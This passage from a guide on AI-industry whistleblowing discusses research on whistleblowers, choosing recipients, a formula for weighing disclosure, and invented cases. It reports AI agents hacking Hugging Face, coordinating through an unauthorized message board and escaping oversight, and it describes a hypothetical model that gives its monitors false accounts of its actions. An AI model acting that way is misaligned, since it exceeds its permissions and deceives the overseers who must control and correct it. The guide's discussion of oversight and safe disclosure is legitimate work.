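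Some of these figures are hard to generalize from this sample. It contains only successful reports, so Beri and Baker couldn't compare them with failures. People also tend to become notable by reporting outside their organization, which would produce a drift towards outside recipients even if most whistleblowers only ever reported to their managers. The drift is probably real, though, because in 2019 Wim Vandekerckhove and Arron Phillips found a similar one in 868 cases from a British advice line, which didn't select callers for fame. The even split between internal and external first reports could easily be a result of how the sample was selected.

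A study of the drug industry suggests that insiders more often start by raising problems within their company. In 2010 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues published interviews with 26 people who had sued pharmaceutical companies under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf. Of the 22 who had worked for the companies, 18 had first tried to fix the problem internally. The interviewees stood to gain 15 to 25 percent of any money the government recovered, but they said their main motives were integrity, justice and altruism. Half of them reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia.

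All of those lawsuits had ended in settlements, so the study leaves out people who sued and lost, as well as people whose managers listened. Interviewees also have an obvious reason to describe their motives favorably. The finding about stress is harder to attribute to these biases, and Beri and Baker think distress also affects whistleblowers' decisions. That is a good reason to plan the later steps before taking the first.

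Many employees do not take the first step of raising a concern internally. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82 percent of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. More than half had done so more than once. When asked why, 42 percent said they feared being blacklisted by the industry, and 40 percent said they feared losing equity.

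Applying the 82 percent to the leading laboratories would require knowing how many people answered and where they worked. The question was also so broad that an engineer who said nothing about an inaccurate sales demonstration counts the same as one who said nothing about a dangerous model. The reasons people gave are more useful than the percentage, because a lawyer can tell an employee whether her equity is at risk, and an anonymous channel makes blacklisting harder.

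None of this research compares insiders who planned their steps with insiders who improvised, so the case for staged disclosure is based more on reasoning than on data.

### Lawyers, advisers, directors and legislators

An insider's own lawyer is usually the best first contact outside the company. Company lawyers represent the company, however friendly they are, and can pass on what she tells them. Her own lawyer must keep what she says confidential, can check which law covers a report, and can often approach an agency without naming her. She should talk to her lawyer before copying any files, because how she obtained a document can become her employer's best argument against her.

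A lawyer can judge whether a report is legal but probably not whether a test result is alarming. The AI Whistleblower Initiative runs a service called Third Opinion to help insiders with the second question. An insider anonymously submits a question that leaves out confidential facts, and the staff look for independent experts to answer it. She could ask whether developers normally release a model when they can no longer follow its reasoning, without describing her company's model. The experts haven't seen the logs, so they can't rule out an innocent explanation, but they can tell her whether the question is worth pursuing. Beri and Baker recommend that any government office for AI whistleblowers consider offering similar advice.

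Psst, a non-profit that Amber Scorah co-founded, offers a digital safe where insiders can leave information. Its lawyers can look for other people with matching concerns, so that nobody has to come forward alone. This is especially helpful to someone who is one of the few people to have seen a test result. But the information could also leak from the safe, and the lawyers may never find a match.

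Inside the company, the directors can overrule the managers. OpenAI's directors also have an unusual legal duty: when they make decisions about safety and security, they must consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026) from Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigns about OpenAI's restructuring, explains that this duty is one of 20 concessions the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured before they let the company restructure. A dated warning to the directors would therefore be evidence of what they knew when they made a safety or security decision. Warning them isn't safe, though, if Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of what followed his security memo, which thezvi retells, is right.

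A member of Congress can question a company but usually can't compel an answer alone, because committees issue subpoenas. Koch and his co-authors write that OpenAI refused to answer when members of Congress asked about incidents. An insider could help by telling a legislator's staff which incident to ask about and which document describes it.

Legislators can also make documents public with less legal risk than most people, because the Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in legislative proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee meeting and put the rest in its record. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that he was immune for what he did at the meeting, but not for arranging private publication afterwards. This immunity does not cover the person who supplies a document to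 a senator.

### What an independent evaluator can see

Most of these intermediaries depend on what the insider tells them. An independent evaluator may be able to look for herself.

OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked on OpenAI's premises over a total of six days, according to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They studied how the agents had used an unauthorized message board to coordinate the attack.

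Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked outside analysts to look only at events between July 7 and July 13. Their 91-page analysis and OpenAI's own 37-page account both appeared on August 26. Only OpenAI's account also covered the time before the attack and the days after it, so readers had to rely mostly on the company for those periods.

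OpenAI could also redact the outside analysis. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note otherwise, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, argued that nobody should call such a report independent, because a company that dislikes a finding can limit future access or stop providing free use of its models. METR says it has taken no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses a significant amount of free model access. Offending an AI company would therefore threaten METR's access to information more than its income, which is still a serious threat to an organization that exists to test models.

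According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since listed what a thorough investigation would need, including running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, searching the training data for similar behavior and interviewing staff. The interviews would matter most to insiders, because an employee could describe a problem to an outside expert as part of her job, as long as her employer agreed that the job covered what she disclosed.

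### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired him along with Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported the company's first explanation, which was that the three had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information.

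The three gave their own accounts a week later, and *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) presents them alongside the company's. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety had told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said OpenAI had told him, only orally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, though he wrote that talking to METR was his job.

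Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep models' reasoning readable so that people can monitor it. According to Koch, Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations. The researchers' joint letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

Wang's account is different. She said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her the access for recruiting work, and the IT staff hadn't removed it when she asked. She says she opened an email by accident and reported it within minutes.

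In the letter, which they published on October 8, all three denied leaking to The Information, a technology news site that had reported on how hard OpenAI's Astra model was to monitor. They also denied any improper dealings with METR. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or narrowing its access, and they said current employees had become afraid to speak.

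OpenAI replied the next day that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not connect the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

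OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. Public evidence also doesn't establish whether METR received anything that OpenAI hadn't approved. The accounts are at least partly compatible. Korbak may have lost his job because of what he told METR, and his managers may sincerely believe that he broke a rule by doing so. To decide whether this was retaliation, an outsider would need to see the messages and learn how OpenAI has treated other employees who broke the same rule.

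Koch and his co-authors, who campaign for whistleblowers, conclude that OpenAI polices its safety staff more strictly than its own behavior. The evidence on these three dismissals doesn't support a conclusion that broad, but they are a fair warning even if OpenAI is right. California's SB 53 doesn't list evaluators among the recipients it protects, so an employee who tells METR more than her managers have approved could lose her job and have no claim under that law. She should ask for written instructions on what she may discuss, which documents she may share and who approves exceptions. If the evaluator asks about something outside those limits, she can refer the question to whoever set them, which at least creates a record of it.

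### The White House accord

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had promised outside scrutiny only two days before the news of the dismissals. On September 29, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

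- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

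According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the companies later agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027. They also aim to hold a board committee meeting by the end of January. But they set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is a good one, even though her company sells assessments of this kind and could gain from stricter rules about who may do the work.

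Under the accord, the auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board. Unless the auditor can also publish them or take them to a regulator, an employee who confides in it is in effect making an internal report to a more expert reader. The auditor's contract with the company will decide whether it can do either. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* acknowledges that confidentiality and publication terms govern its work with outside testers. An employee should therefore ask an auditor whether it will keep her name from the company and what it can do if the board ignores its findings.

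The accord could help regulators indirectly. If an auditor tells a company's board that the company's controls don't work, and the company then assures the public that they do, an insider who knows about the audit can point a regulator to both the public statement and the audit document that contradicts it.

### Why the public usually comes last

In the early 1980s the philosopher Richard De George proposed conditions for whistleblowing that business ethics courses still teach. He argued that an employee may go public if the company will do serious harm and she has told her immediate superior and then exhausted the internal procedures, up to the board if necessary. She has a duty to go public only if she also has documents that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to think that publicity will work.

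The European Court of Human Rights takes a similar view in *Guja v. Moldova* (2008). The prosecutor general's office had fired Iacob Guja, a press officer, for giving a newspaper two letters that suggested political interference in a criminal case. The judges held that an employee should first go to a superior or another competent body, and to the public only as a last resort. They still ruled for Guja, partly because Moldova had given him no effective alternative. The "Right to Warn" letter accepted the same principle, and the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

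The best reason for this order is that an insider who reports confidentially can still publish later. The recipients may also know something she doesn't, such as that a fix is already under way. If she is wrong, they can find out without frightening anyone or ruining a colleague's reputation.

If a whistleblower must exhaust every other channel first, slow recipients control how long she waits. George Galatis spent years pursuing his complaints about the Millstone nuclear plant, and an AI company can train and replace several models in that time. She therefore needs a date after which she will treat silence as a refusal, and she needs to know when to skip a step.

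Urgency is one such reason. If a company plans to release a dangerous model on Friday, a regulator that answers within three months is no use. A public warning helps only if people can act on it. Customers who learn that an AI agent is deleting files can disconnect it the same day, but they can't do much if they learn that someone may be planning to steal a model's weights.

An insider has reason to bypass anyone who is likely to destroy evidence. Usually this means going straight to an investigator rather than a newspaper, because a news story would alert the company as much as a complaint to its managers would. A lawyer can ask an agency to demand that the company preserve its records before anyone there knows about the complaint. The insider can help by finding out how long the company normally keeps the relevant logs.

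A recipient may also have a conflict of interest, because the complaint is about that recipient or because the person accused controls its budget or staff. The first remedy is again to go to a more independent official. The public becomes the right recipient when every official who could act is implicated or has already approved the conduct. The congressional intelligence committees, for example, had approved the NSA's telephone program before Edward Snowden exposed it.

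Publicity can sometimes protect the insider as well. Beri and Baker point out that an employer may hesitate to punish a well-known insider because it would look like retaliation. This is an argument for telling people that she has made a report, which she can do without publishing its contents.

### Comparing recipients with numbers

A simple formula can help an insider compare recipients:

value of telling a recipient = (chance it acts × harm averted) − (chance of a leak × harm enabled)

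Suppose an employee has found a way of phrasing questions that makes a model already on sale explain how to grow a dangerous virus, and her managers have decided not to fix the problem. She scores the harm that a recipient could avert by acting at 100. She scores the harm from a leak of the phrasing at 400, because it also works on other companies' models. If she describes the problem without the phrasing, a leak would still tell criminals that such a trick exists, and she scores that harm at 10. These numbers and the chances in the table are invented.

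| Recipient | Chance it acts | Chance of a leak | Value with the phrasing | Value without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 30% | 5% | 30 − 20 = 10 | 30 − 0.5 = 29.5 |
| Security agency | 25% | 1% | 25 − 4 = 21 | 25 − 0.1 = 24.9 |
| The public | 20% | 100% | 20 − 400 = −380 | 20 − 10 = 10 |

If she includes the phrasing, the security agency is the best choice because it is less likely to leak it. Otherwise, the regulator is better. The agency's secrecy outweighs the regulator's greater chance of acting only when the harm enabled is above 125.

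The table assumes that recipients are just as likely to act without the phrasing, perhaps because they can get it from the company. If the regulator found her less convincing without it and its chance of acting fell below 25.4 percent, the agency would again be the better choice. Before deciding to withhold the phrasing, she should therefore ask whether the regulator can get it elsewhere.

She can also use the formula to decide when to wait. Suppose she leaves the phrasing out and considers only the regulator and the public, whose decisions are independent. If she tells both at once, the chance that at least one acts is 44 percent, so the value is 44 − 10 = 34. If she tells the regulator first and publishes only if it fails to act, she publishes in 70 percent of cases. The expected harm from disclosure then falls from 10 to about 7, and the value rises to about 37, as long as the delay does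 no harm. But if waiting would reduce the harm that publicity could avert by more than about a fifth, she should tell both at once.

Nobody has good estimates of these chances. Beri and Baker cite figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers. The number of recipients was about 0.2 percent of the number of tips, but this ratio doesn't measure how often the commission acts on tips, because many are worthless, awards can come years after a tip, and the commission can act without paying one. The formula also leaves out retaliation against the insider and the possibility that an agency will exploit a dangerous method instead of fixing it. The insider can use the formula mainly to find which of her guesses the decision depends on and check that one first.

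### Four cases

In these invented cases, the insider is a safety employee in California whose managers have already heard the concern and rejected it.

| Danger | First outside recipient | What to withhold | When to go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false safety statement | State attorney general | The model's design, customers' data | The company repeats the statement after a deadline passes |
| A dangerous biological capability | The Commerce Department's testing center | Prompts, answers, the pathogen's name | The company schedules a release without new safeguards |
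| Stolen model weights | FBI | The security flaw, from everyone who isn't investigating or fixing it | The company misses a reporting deadline, or copies appear online |
| A model that deceives its monitors | An evaluator she is authorized to talk to, otherwise the attorney general | Instructions for getting past the monitor | The company gives the model more freedom or shuts the evaluator out |

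#### A false safety statement

The company tells customers that people watch every dangerous test of its models, but she knows that several ran unattended. California's attorney general is a good recipient because he already brings this kind of case. On November 16, 2026, the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it kept its experimental testing under strict control and constant oversight, yet ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The state relies on its general unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not an AI-specific law. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

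She should send the statement, its date, and the name and location of the test records that contradict it. The investigators can demand the records, so she doesn't need to copy them or explain how the model works. She could give the office three months. If the company then repeats the claim to promote a new model and the office has shown no interest, she can go to the Federal Trade Commission and to a legislator who could hold a hearing. Publishing the contradiction would enable almost no harm, so the main reason to delay going to a journalist is her own legal risk.

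#### A dangerous biological capability

If a researcher's tests suggest that an unreleased model can help a beginner make a pathogen, she needs a reader who can evaluate those tests. That suggests the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though its name may have changed. It has no reporting channel for individuals, so her lawyer should ask which official deals with her company and send that person an unclassified summary.

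The summary can show how strong the evidence is without revealing how to cause harm. For example, she could write that 6 of 10 beginners completed a laboratory procedure with the model's help and only 1 of 10 without it, and give the test's name and date. She should leave out the prompts, the model's answers and the name of the pathogen, because an attacker could learn from them what to try.

She should act again as soon as the company schedules a release without better safeguards, and not wait for the release itself, especially if the company plans to publish the weights. She should next tell the attorney general, who can compare the decision with the company's published safety framework. If the release is days away and no official has replied, she can reasonably warn the public that the model failed a biological safety test, but she should still not explain how to repeat it.

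#### Stolen model weights

An employee who notices that someone has copied a model's weights to an unknown server should tell the security team at once, unless she suspects someone on that team. If managers decide to keep the theft private, as OpenAI's executives did with a hacker's 2023 breach of its messaging system, she should go to the FBI. She can give its agents the server's address, the time of the transfer and the name of the account. She shouldn't tell colleagues who aren't handling the theft about the suspect or the security flaw, because gossip could warn the thief or show someone else how to get in.

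The FBI may never tell her what it is doing, so events she can observe are better reasons to take the matter elsewhere than the FBI's silence. If her company signed the EU's Code of Practice and she learns that it has missed the deadline for reporting the theft, she can tell the AI Office. If the flaw still hasn't been fixed weeks later, she can go to a congressional intelligence committee, which can ask the FBI and the company why. A public warning makes sense once copies of the model are circulating online, because secrecy then does little to protect an investigation, and other people need to prepare for a model that anyone can run without its safeguards.

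#### A model that deceives its monitors

An internal model sometimes gives the monitoring software a false account of what it has done. Nobody has been hurt, the company has promised nothing about this behavior, and she can find no law that forbids it. An independent evaluator is most likely to understand the evidence, and she could talk to one if her written instructions allow it. If they don't, she could write to the board's safety committee. She could also report to the attorney general under SB 53 if she reasonably believes that the model could cause a catastrophe by escaping its developer's control. The attorney general may be unable to act yet, but would have her report on file.

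She should describe how often and on what kinds of task the deception happens, and what the company has tried, but leave out the exact wording that fools the monitor. Human attackers could use that wording, and later models might too, since developers train them on text from the internet.

If the company gives the model access to more systems, releases it without a repair, or stops the evaluator from reporting the problem, she has good reason to disclose it more widely. The argument for telling the public last is weakest in this case, because a careful description enables little harm, no official has clear authority to demand a repair, and many of the researchers who might find one are outside the company. The law still probably wouldn't protect her if she went straight to a newspaper, so testifying at a legislative hearing, preferably under subpoena, would be a safer way to make the problem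 public.
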